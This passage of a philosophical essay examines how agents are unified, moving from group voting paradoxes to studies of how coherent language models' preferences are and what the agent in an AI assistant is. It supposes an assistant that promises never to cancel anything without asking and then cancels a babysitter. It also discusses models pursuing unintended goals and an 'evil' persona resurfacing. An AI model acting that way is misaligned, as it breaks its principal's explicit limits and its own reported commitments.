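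"Bargain" is partly a metaphor, since tomorrow's self can't make today's self an offer, or punish it once it has gone. The agreement lasts because one person forecasts her own behaviour, and to do that she has to remember her past choices and care about the later rewards as hers. Ainslie's account therefore needs some unity, though less than Bratman's, on which she resists temptation partly because she wants to govern herself over time. Ainslie (2012), in *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, concedes that "we experience ourselves as basically unitary", and that people have hardly noticed the bundling he considers central to intention. The bargain can also be a bad one. He uses the same theory to explain pathological over-control, and a miser could bundle his purchases so tightly that he never buys a coat.

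### A committee with consistent views

Members of a group can make each other offers, so groups show more clearly what bargaining or voting can do. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Suppose three friends run a café and will open in the evenings only if customers would come (P) and the staff would stay (Q).

| Member | P | Q | P and Q |
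|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member of a group can be consistent even though the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit discusses a similar case from law, in which three judges must order a retrial if the earlier court used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third neither. A majority rejects each ground, yet two of the three judges want a retrial.

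List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. On connected questions like these, any procedure will sometimes leave the group with inconsistent or incomplete views if it allows members to hold any consistent views, counts them equally, and settles every question in the same way from their answers to that question alone. A group that wants consistent and complete views must therefore give up one of these conditions. The friends could stop settling each question separately and instead vote on P and Q and accept whatever follows, vote on whether to open and then give up P or Q, or let earlier decisions bind later ones. They could also let Ann decide everything.

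If they vote on P and Q and accept what follows, the café opens although two of the three think that it shouldn't. Suppose they add a third condition, that the council would grant a licence, and each friend thinks that a different condition fails. Each condition then gets two votes, and the café opens although none of them believes that all three conditions hold. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat the group as having views of its own, because we can't infer them from its members' views on the same question.

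Some philosophers think this hides what is really going on. Ben doesn't want to open, because he thinks the staff would leave. If the friends vote on each condition, he can get his way by also voting against P, even though he believes it. The group then officially holds that customers wouldn't come, although Ann and Ben both think they would. To explain this, we have to refer to Ben's tactics, not the café's beliefs. This explains one vote well, but it doesn't show that the group isn't an agent. In the example adapted from Iris Murdoch, a mother's jealousy determines what she believes about her son's wife, and she is still an agent.

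*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* presents what it calls a first empirical test of whether the voting problem commits social scientists to believing in group minds. It concludes that the problem is about how to design institutions, and that we don't expect majority voting to be rational in the way we expect a person to be. This seems right about groups that only count votes. But it doesn't rule out groups that hold themselves to consistency, which are the groups List and Pettit's argument needs.

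### One human, several agents

The philosopher Carol Rovane goes further and denies that each agent must correspond to one human body. On her view, something is a single agent if it is committed to deliberating from one point of view, weighing everything within it together and acting on the result. People take on this commitment for projects that require it, and biology doesn't determine how far it must extend. Several people might pool their reasons so thoroughly that they deliberate as one agent. One human being might also contain several agents, if she ran parts of her life from separate points of view and never weighed the reasons in one against those in another.

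Gunnarsson's Donnie Brasco is a policeman on weekdays and a criminal at weekends. By Rovane's standard he is one agent, though he looks like two, because he is still trying to weigh his two lives together, even if he hasn't succeeded. He would become two agents only if he gave up trying. Those two would share a body, so they would have to agree on who travels where and when, but that wouldn't make them one agent, just as sharing an office doesn't make two firms one.

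If the commitment creates the agent, it is harder to see who makes it, since the agent can't have existed beforehand. Rovane can answer that commitments may grow out of the thinking that already goes on in a human being or a group, just as a club can come into existence without having founded itself. This brings her view close to Korsgaard's, which also allows for agents of different sizes. But Korsgaard thinks we have to unify ourselves in order to act, while Rovane thinks how much to unify depends on what we want to do.

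### Intelligent agents as coalitions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who left OpenAI to work independently, introduced a "coalitional frame" in *Coalitional agency*, a post about whether AI systems' goals would converge on a single simple one as the systems became more intelligent. In 2025 he proposed what he called a rough sketch of a more general idea, that we should think of intelligent agents as made of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, and that are themselves made of smaller agents. *Richard Ngo*, a description of the research he supervises, lists a project that treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly shared interests, much as Ainslie does.

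The standard way to merge two agents that maximise expected utility is to maximise a weighted average of their utilities. Ngo objects with the example of Alice and Bob, who each value every extra cake as much as the last. The merged agent will give all the cakes to the one whose utility has the greater weight, and if the weights are equal, it won't care who gets them. Similarly, no weighting of the third creature's two needs will make it take turns.

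Some readers defended the standard view. One argued that Alice would gladly accept a merger that gives every cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, since she might get twice as many cakes half the time. Another argued that Alice and Bob would never settle for a deal if another suited both better, and that the deals that pass this test amount to maximising a weighted sum, sometimes after a coin toss. Ngo replied that such mergers break down when the bargaining is less than ideal, because each side has an incentive to lie about its costs, and whoever finds out that no more cake is coming has an incentive to break the deal.

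He therefore looks for procedures that are "incentive-compatible", meaning that each part does best by following them honestly. One example is letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. For a single agent, he suggests a market to settle what it predicts, in which the parts buy and sell shares in claims about the world, and auctions to settle what it does. In the auctions, the parts would bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward, so none would gain by bidding more than it expects to get. The winner has to control the whole plan, because a complicated plan is useless if only some of its steps happen. Only the second creature gets anywhere because, in effect, it auctions whole trips while the first auctions single steps.

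Voting would settle what the agent values. Ngo favours a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose the parent's love of company and her love for her children have half the votes each. Each values its favourite evening at 100, the other's favourite at 0, and one quick drink followed by the next train at 70. If both vote for their favourites, each gets 50 on average. If both vote for the quick drink, each gets 70, so the lottery encourages compromise. Ngo admits that it also encourages the parts to take extreme positions at first to win bigger concessions.

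Another critic objected that some agents have no such parts. A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions has the single aim of winning, and if every agent consisted of agents, the division would never end. Ngo replied that it ends with parts that do something very simple, such as picking up a cup within the next second, where planning and habit are hard to tell apart. The critic also described the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that looks and acts like a single jellyfish. Parts that cooperate this closely, the critic said, become components of one machine, and it is more useful to treat the whole as one ordinary agent.

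Ngo's best reply is about beings that can't calculate everything. Suppose one part of a person has worked out a clever, convoluted plan, and another part can't find the flaw but has seen many such plans fail. If she forced both parts into one system of concepts, she might lose the warning. Ngo accepts that a coalition and a single maximiser would behave alike if they could plan almost perfectly. His argument shows why coalitions are useful to limited beings, but not that every capable being must be one. *The cosmopolitan-Leviathan enthymeme* (2023) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that a strong mind should be a society of agents, that it naturally becomes or remains one, and that it has to be one.

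### When every part gains

A coalition is more likely to hold together if every part is better off inside it. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, work out when this is possible. They represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to outcomes, which stand for both its preferences and its expectations. To combine agents, they raise each agent's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiply the results together for each outcome, and rescale them to add up to 100%. A part gains if the average logarithm of its own probabilities is higher when outcomes are drawn from the combined agent's probabilities than when they are drawn from its own.

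Suppose the parent can also bring her colleagues home, and that her two motives have equal weight.

| Outcome | Love of company | Love for her children | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the bar | 30% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Go home alone | 0.1% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Bring the colleagues home | 69.9% | 69.9% | 95.3% |

Each motive's score rises from −0.62 to −0.53 because the option they both like best becomes far more likely. If the bar and home were the only options, the two motives couldn't both gain. For example, if one motive gave the bar 60% and the other gave it 80%, the combined figure would fall in between, which is better for the first motive and worse for the second.

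Lee and colleagues also prove that averaging the probabilities can never help one part without harming another. Averaging is the same as drawing lots to choose which part decides alone, so by this measure Ngo's lottery can benefit everyone only if the parts have agreed on a compromise before they vote. In some sets, the parts can't all gain, whatever weights they are given. Even when an agent gains by joining a group, some of its own parts may lose, as a person's desire for sleep might in a hard-working team.

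Lee and colleagues also show that we can write any agent, in their sense, as a combination of as many different parts as we like. So even if someone's behaviour fits such a combination, that is no evidence that she has those parts. They say that the components needn't correspond to anything identifiable inside a system.

### An outcome or a will

*Hierarchical Agency* calls for a theory in which the whole is the same type of thing as its parts, a condition that many of these proposals may fail. It rejects theories in which agents vote and the result is only a "contract". A contract records what the parties agreed to but doesn't pursue anything, so it isn't the same type of thing as they are.

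A procedure can produce minimal agency without a ruler if its results constrain what happens later. If the friends who run the café vote once to open on Friday, they have only an outcome. Suppose they have also agreed to open in the evenings only while customers come and the staff are willing to stay. In the autumn the staff refuse, so the friends close early, look for new staff and resume evening opening in the spring. Their agreement now guides them through events they never voted on, and they try another means when one fails. On Dennett's view of goals as patterns in behaviour, this is enough for the café to have an aim.

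Full agency is harder to achieve, because the action must also count as the agent's own. Ben can lose a vote and still say "we decided", because he accepts the way the friends decide things, but a craving can't accept a procedure. Suppose an addict's craving and her wish to abstain settle into a stable pattern in which she takes the drug only at weekends. She plans around this pattern and restores it after every lapse. By the standard used for the café, she pursues an aim. But she may regard the arrangement as forced on her by her craving, and its stability doesn't make it hers, as with Hinchman's addict who plans.

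## How consistent the aims of language models are

A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text and usually train further to act as an assistant. Researchers can give a model the same choice many times and count how often it picks each option, whereas nobody can replay the evening of the parent at the office door to see how often she goes for the drink. A model's answers often vary, and several studies treat this variation as a sign of how well its aims fit together.

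But answers can vary for different reasons. Suppose the parent did relive the evening many times and chose the drink half the time. She might have no view and pick at random. She might go along with whichever option somebody mentions first. Or her love of company and her love for her children might both be strong, and she might act on one on some evenings and on the other on the rest. She resembles someone with a divided will only in the last case, where she has rival aims.

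Random variation appears when we repeat a question exactly, and averaging many answers mostly cancels it out. Sensitivity to wording appears when we reword a question without changing the choice it offers. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) offers models a treatment that saves 100 people for certain or one with a one-in-three chance of saving 300, then describes the certain option differently. Rival aims are harder to detect. Each should guide the model's choices when the other isn't at stake, just as the first creature walks to the water if we heat the whole strip. The choice between them should also shift steadily as we make one side more attractive.

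### Fitting utilities to forced choices

The best-known evidence that language models have coherent aims comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had models choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from 510 outcomes in 30 categories, including personal finances and global politics. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, assuming that utilities vary at random around an average and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If two outcomes have the same average, the model picks each half the time. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simplified version in which all utilities vary equally widely. In that version, the model picks an outcome about 76% of the time if its average is one standard deviation higher than the other's, and about 92% if it is two higher.

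The better the fitted utilities predict a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are on this measure. Researchers can also look directly for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) tested all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, ten times each. It then drew sets of three at random and counted how often the answers were circular.

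Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fit a utility function better and were more transitive and more complete. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also found a good fit for seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on questions about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. The models also passed checks for transitivity.

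A good fit doesn't explain the variation that remains, because this method treats all of it as random. If a model's answers depended on the wording, or if two aims alternately determined them, the fitted utilities would vary more widely in either case. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* scores models from 0 to 1, where 1 means consistent preferences and 0 means ambivalence on average. On this scale, a parent torn equally between her friends and her children would score the same as someone who cared about neither.

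The fitted utilities may also reveal little about what a model does in other situations. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a "Utility-Behavior Gap" in experiments that used the same fitted rankings. Answers can also depend on how researchers ask. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) looks at models that estimate a person's preferences from a description. If a model values one offer at $200 and another at $150, it should also say that $50 would make up for getting the second instead of the first. The paper finds that the models' judgments are not consistent. It compares averages over many answers, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. Since the preferences belong to somebody else, though, the result bears only indirectly on the model's own aims.

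People aren't perfectly consistent either. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites a finding that ChatGPT made more coherent budget decisions than human subjects did, but it also cites a finding that models choose irregularly between money and comfort.

### Making one option better by degrees

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) put these preferences to a harder test. Someone who prefers an excellent generator to a mediocre one, and a mediocre generator to a weekend away, should also prefer the excellent generator to the weekend. If she chooses the weekend instead, her preferences are circular.

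Of the 510 outcomes, Ajayi and colleagues selected ones with a feature they could strengthen or weaken. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, making a seven-step "ladder". They then used GPT-5.5 to check the order of the steps in several ways, and kept the 100 of 146 ladders that passed.

They compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and swapped the order of the two options in half of the trials. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to 0 so that each model gave its most likely answer. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement produced a curve of seven win rates, for 3,000 curves per model. A curve passed if the win rate never fell from one step to the next. For example, a curve failed if the model chose step 4 in half of the trials and step 5 in only 45%.

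On average, 59.5% of curves passed across 16 versions of the models. The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with reasoning, where the model writes out its thinking before it answers, and without it.

| Model | Curves that passed, no reasoning | Curves that passed, with reasoning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | +32.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | +20.2 |
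| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | +17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | +4.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | +2.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | −8.8 |

Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and so did Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that doesn't reason, with 60.0%. The researchers point out that this isn't a clean test of scale, because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

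Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. This is true of the GPT-5.4 family, but the gains for Opus 4.6 and Nemotron were small, and GLM-4.5 got worse. They acknowledge that the pattern may be specific to how OpenAI trained GPT-5.4.

Their test is strict, because a curve fails if the win rate dips at any of six places. If a model had a 5% chance of a dip at each place, independently of the others, about 74% of its curves would pass, which is GPT-5.4 Mini's score with reasoning. So these results don't conflict much with the finding that fitted utilities predict 94% of choices. Ajayi and colleagues also found that, for about 95% of ladders, knowing which step a model faced helped to predict choices they had held back. The models' choices generally moved in the right direction, with local reversals.

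In another way the test is too easy, because a flat curve passes. A model that always chose the weekend, however good the generator, would have a win rate of 0 at every step. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed most often, but its choices rose reliably with the steps in only 58.0% of its curves, the lowest share of any model. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning passed least often of the models trained as assistants, but its choices rose reliably in 86.1% of curves. Turning on reasoning lowered this share for all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of their improvement may come from responding less to the steps. (Opus 4.6 had also written the ladders, which may have helped it.)

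Random variation can't explain many of the reversals at temperature 0. The models may still lack firm preferences, since at that setting a model that leans 51 to 49 towards an option will choose it nearly every time. Sensitivity to wording is the most likely cause of the reversals, because each step is a new sentence. Ajayi and colleagues also suggest this, and they acknowledge that a model may not distinguish some neighbouring steps.

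They also suggest that models may have learned the contradictions in what people write about subjects they disagree on, such as freedom and religion. This explanation is closer to the idea that models have rival aims. Without reasoning, only 38% of curves about personal freedom and 40% of those about religion passed, compared with 68% of those about life and species. But the test had only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, so a few awkwardly written ladders could produce the same pattern.

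Each ladder also varies only one feature, so it never makes one aim more attractive while holding a competing aim fixed. Strengthening two features separately would be a better way to look for rival aims. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) includes part of the method this would need. It combines 15 kinds of choice task to estimate how much a model cares about other people's outcomes and about the environment, and it accounts for imperfect decisions as well as preferences.

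### When errors differ from one attempt to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how capable AI systems will fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might do things that serve no goal. To tell these apart, they run a model many times on the same task and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if all the error comes from bias and 1 if all of it comes from variance.

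For programming tasks, incoherence is calculated from which automatic tests the model's code passes. Suppose a task has ten tests, and two models each fail two of them on every attempt. One model always fails the same two, so all its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. The other fails a random pair each time, so it passes each test 80% of the time. Its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its total error is 0.2, the same as the first model's, but 80% of it is variance, so its incoherence is 0.8.

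The main study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 attempts per question in most tests. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. Hägele and colleagues found that:

- Incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might only mean that harder questions take longer, so they also divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was more incoherent, though about equally accurate.
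- Telling a model to reason for longer slightly lowered incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.
- Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance and left the bias alone.
- As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they became less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

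RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that almost never errs scores close to 1 if its few errors are scattered, whereas a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. He also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. One of the researchers replied that incoherence did rise with intelligence in two of the three settings. But one of these was a survey of people's opinions about how intelligent and coherent different beings and organisations are, and the other used small models that the researchers had trained to imitate a simple mathematical procedure. The evidence from actual language models was mixed, and the researchers' revised summary reports an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and incoherence.

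Hägele and colleagues have conceded part of this. One of them wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Another defended the measure, arguing that if a model pursues an unintended goal, we are better off if the goal isn't the same every time. This is a fair point about safety, but the original objection still applies. The first creature, for example, turns back at 4 and again at 5 on every run. If its task is to reach water and warmth, all its error is bias, so it is perfectly coherent by this measure even though its steps undo one another.

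*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* offers a different explanation for why incoherence rises with longer reasoning. It suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers seem plausible than a short one can, in which case the rise would reflect the questions and not the models. If that is right, longer reasoning still goes with more scattered errors, but we can't conclude that the models lose track of what they are trying to do.

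The variance also mixes different causes. Each attempt at the science and general-knowledge questions came with different worked examples in the prompt, so the answers could vary because of those examples as well as by chance. The effects of rival aims would count as bias if one aim always won, and as variance if two took turns. Sonnet 4's answers to a question about being disconnected differed on nearly every attempt, but chance alone could produce this, so it may not reflect ambivalence.

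Developers have since replaced the models in this study, which date from summer 2025 or earlier, and the models Ajayi and colleagues tested are no longer the newest. The software repairs are the closest these studies come to testing long-running agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, but each repair is a single, well-defined job. A commenter on RobertM's post doubts that agents could be growing less coherent while companies compete on how long a task their agents can complete. Long tasks are a good test of whether an agent's steps work together toward a goal. But an agent could finish more of these tasks while its remaining failures became more scattered, so both sides could be right.

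### Must a next-word predictor have circular preferences?

These studies measure how consistent particular models are, but Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that no amount of scaling could make a language model fully consistent, because of how it produces its answers. A model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text, then either picks the most likely word or draws one at random according to those probabilities. Goldstein assumes that an ideal model's probabilities depend on what sentences mean, and so fit together across different questions, and that the model is uncertain which preferences the text will go on to express.

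Suppose a model spreads its probability over four rankings of the options A, B and C, and always gives the likeliest answer.

| Ranking, best first | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| Likeliest answer | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

The model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, which exposes it to a money pump. In effect, each choice is a majority vote among the rankings, and the results are inconsistent, as they were for the three friends who voted separately on each question about their café.

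The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on how the model spreads its probability. If one ranking had more than half, the most likely answer would always follow that ranking, so the choices couldn't form a circle. Even wide uncertainty doesn't always produce one. For example, if the rankings are A, B, C (0.4), C, B, A (0.3) and B, A, C (0.3), the model chooses B over A, A over C and B over C, which is consistent. Goldstein accepts that how often models choose inconsistently will depend partly on whether the rankings they consider largely agree.

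If the model draws its answers at random, two rankings are enough to produce circular answers. It might use one ranking to compare A with B and B with C, and the other to compare C with A. But it might also answer the same question differently when asked again, so this is random variation and not a settled circular preference.

Goldstein's assumption about meaning is an ideal that existing models don't fully meet. He mentions the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can't say who the first woman in space was. A model could avoid circles by adjusting some of its answers to fit others, regardless of what its other probabilities imply. Goldstein replies that this would make the model worse at predicting text, and training rewards accurate prediction. But developers also train models to give answers that users prefer.

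He also argues that choosing the most likely word is a different task from working out which option is best. The tasks do differ, but a model can do the first by doing the second. The most likely continuation of "17 × 3 =" is the right answer, and a model that has learned to multiply will put nearly all its probability on 51. A model might likewise put nearly all its probability on whichever option it ranks higher. Goldstein thinks that training discourages such certainty, because the text that models learn from expresses many different preferences. Researchers can measure how certain models are about such choices, and the transitivity checks in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* suggest that circular preferences aren't common, at least among the outcomes it tested.

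The argument applies mainly to questions asked in separate conversations. Within one conversation, as Goldstein acknowledges, a model can take its earlier answers into account. If it has chosen A over B and B over C, it can then choose A over C to stay consistent. Thornley's policy for people with gaps in their preferences similarly relied on memory.

Goldstein thinks that inconsistent outputs cast doubt on whether language models could have beliefs and desires. People are inconsistent too, but we can explain their lapses as noise or as specific biases that distort an underlying set of aims. He says a language model's inconsistencies are better explained by the fact that it follows its word probabilities. But the parent's colleagues have good reason to treat her as having wishes, whatever processes in her brain produce her choices. If fitted utilities predict most of a model's choices, we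 may have good reason to treat the model that way too.

Even if Goldstein is right that models will inevitably make cyclic choices, this wouldn't show that they have rival aims. The four rankings in his example are guesses about how a text will continue. Someone who is unsure whether the parent will go to the bar or go home doesn't thereby have conflicting aims of her own.

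## What a unity requirement would mean for AI systems

Suppose the parent lets an AI assistant manage her Thursday evenings. It can read her calendar, send messages and buy train tickets, and it has told her that it will never cancel anything without asking her. The following week it cancels the babysitter without asking. We have to know what "the assistant" refers to before we can say whether it broke its promise or whether its aims conflict.

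### What the agent would be

One answer is the trained network, the fixed set of numbers, or weights, that training produced. The network outlasts every conversation. But talking to the parent doesn't change it, and at the same moment it is helping thousands of other people and playing a villain for some of them. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the network partly for these reasons. The parent isn't dealing with one machine either. A provider may process her first message in New York, her second in Texas and her third in California, and each machine handles many other conversations.

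Chalmers concludes in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to "quasi-agents", virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin prefer a slightly narrower unit, one model running through one conversation. If the provider switches models mid-conversation, Beckmann and Butlin count two successive minds, because the new model has to reread the transcript and form its own internal states.

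Jonathan Birch argues that even in a conversation with a single model, only the transcript and the sameness of the weights link one step to the next, so the lasting partner we seem to talk to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a network also stores internal states for each word and reuses them at later words. By their count, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 such links to produce the 101st word of a text. This only partly answers Birch because, as they explain, the model can rebuild almost exactly the same states from the transcript when a conversation moves to another server, so the links carry little that the transcript and weights don't already fix. But the links do let something settled early in a reply guide what comes later, and that is probably the connection that matters for a theory of action.

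Perhaps the parent is talking to a character. Murray Shanahan and colleagues introduced this role-play view in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), a year after a writer called Janus described language models as simulators of characters. They compare a model to someone answering in a game of twenty questions who never picked an object. Each answer fits the earlier ones and rules out some objects. If you asked the model several times, from the same point in the game, to reveal its object, it might name a candle, then a lamp, then a torch. They say it likewise keeps a range of roles open and never commits to one. Shanahan's later *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) adds that a user can go back and take the conversation down another branch. The role-play view is close to Dennett's example of a novel-writing machine, which produces Gilbert's life story without being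 Gilbert.

More recent work describes one of the characters as more lasting. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) say in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training on text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Beckmann and Butlin describe supporting evidence from Lu and colleagues, who recorded the internal states of three models as they played 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the differences between roles in one model, while another needed 19 to reach the same share. In all three, the most important dimension measured how far the model had moved from its usual assistant role. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the individual might be a stable character, either within one conversation or wherever the model plays it.

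The parent's assistant also has tools and a file of notes about her. Many developers would call the whole system the agent, and it is the only candidate that could both remember her rule next week and cancel a babysitter.

### Does anything in a language model take sides?

On Frankfurt's account, a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A language model can write that it would rather be honest than agreeable, but to meet this condition it would also need an internal state that functions as that want.

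Anthropic guides the training of its model Claude with a written constitution that describes a character and its values. Such a document ranks motives, but the ranking starts out as the developer's. On Frankfurt's view, this origin wouldn't matter as long as the model now identified with the ranking.

Researchers have also found directions in a network's internal states that correspond to traits such as malice and sycophancy. Beckmann and Butlin call them "gateway features" because activity along one of them seems to determine which of many learned ways of responding the model uses. Strengthening the "evil" direction makes the model's answers malicious, and weakening it makes them less so. These directions help to determine what moves the system, as an effective second-order volition does in a person. But a direction can select a motive without the system having any wish to be moved by it.

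The model's preferences seem to change with its character. Gilg and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin describe, found an internal signal that was strong for tasks the assistant favours, such as creative writing, and weak for writing a fraudulent email. When the model took on the evil character, the signal became strong for fraud. Frankfurt's unwilling addict still hates his craving when he acts on it, but the model's preference changed to match the character it had taken on. The signal shows no sign of a deeper preference about which character should act, although a single signal could easily miss one.

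Models that write out their reasoning allow a better test. Suppose a model writes "the user wants me to agree, but I should be honest" and then disagrees. Researchers could delete or reverse that sentence and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the sentence has some of the effect of a second-order volition. If it doesn't, the sentence is more like the split-brain patient's story about the chicken shed. Until such evidence exists, the cautious conclusion is that a language model resembles Frankfurt's wanton, which he counts as an agent.

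Nietzsche's account fits AI systems more easily, because it doesn't require anything to take sides. Beckmann and Butlin say that later training leaves the other characters in the network and shifts the balance towards the Assistant, which sounds like an order of rank. An evil character can reappear unprompted, which suggests that the order depends on suppressing the other characters, as with Nietzsche's Socrates, rather than using them.

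### One body and many copies

Korsgaard argued that a person has to reconcile their motives somehow because those motives share one body. Nothing similar forces a trained network to reconcile the different pieces of advice it gives. In the same second, it can advise one parent to stay at the bar and another to go home. If unity has to come from sharing a body, the network has no unity.

Within a single conversation, by contrast, the model produces one reply at a time, so it can't both cancel the babysitter and keep her. But the first creature has this kind of unity too as it goes back and forth between 4 and 5, and such unity guarantees very little.

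Copies of an AI system can also face the same pressure to unify as an agent with a single body. Suppose one copy of the assistant handles the parent's messages and another buys her tickets. One tells her colleagues that she is coming for a drink, while the other books her a ticket for ten past six. Each action is sensible on its own, but the two plans conflict. Copies that act on the same calendar need a way of settling what to do, just as the friends who run the café do. Since Korsgaard allows agents of different sizes, the copies that manage one calendar could form one agent on her view, without including the copies that serve strangers. The one-body argument therefore still applies to AI systems, but only to whatever shares the consequences, which is usually not the whole network.

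### Plans in a file

On Bratman's account, agents are unified over time because they settle on plans and stick to them. Something like this happens within a single reply. Beckmann and Butlin report an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, and it steered the wording towards that ending. That representation behaves like a small intention. The experiment also shows that a model can settle on something before saying it, so we can't assume that it never has an object in mind in the game of twenty questions. If a different model took over after the second line's opening words, "His hunger", it might end the line with another word.

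A plan for next Thursday has to be stored outside the reply, in the conversation's history or in a file. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that this is enough. They point out that the network keeps no record between calls, so the lasting agent depends on how somebody selects, shortens and orders the text the network receives. If a summary drops the parent's rule about cancellations, the agent no longer has that rule.

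People rely on notes too. Someone who forgets every appointment but always obeys her diary can keep to a plan as well as anyone, so a plan can be stored on paper as long as it governs the later action. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes recalling the ingredients of an identity from having that identity operate, and compares this to the difference between playing the notes of a chord one after another and playing them together. The assistant might correctly recite all of the parent's rules whenever she asks, yet take only the budget into account at the step where it cancels the babysitter.

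By Bratman's standard, a stored plan unifies an assistant over time only if the assistant treats it as settled in later steps and reopens it only for good reason. The fourth creature does this with its schedule, and an AI system could apparently do the same. Whether the plan would then speak for the assistant is less clear. Bratman gives that authority to policies about how much weight to give one's own desires, but the parent, not the assistant, wrote this policy.

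### Whether such systems are agents at all

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models have the kind of agency that responsibility requires. Such an agent owns its commitments, which requires having states that mean something to it. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, not mistaken, because only its users take the reading to be about anything. Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's sentences. On this view, drawing the next word at random from the likely ones isn't choosing it, and a model has no "unified perspective" from which to endorse or disown what it produces. This is a version of the middle claim, that full agency requires unity.

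Keshet is right that randomness doesn't make anyone an author. But if a model gives "no" a 99% chance after working through a problem, the random draw adds little, and we should ask what produced the 99%. Keshet's answer relies on the fact that training rewards predicting the next word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this kind of argument the "redescription fallacy", because it mistakes the target of training for a full description of what the trained system does. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for leaving descendants, but that doesn't fully describe what people do. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions that several theories set for inner representation. If so, the comparison with a thermometer is too simple, though a system could represent the world without owning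 any of its commitments.

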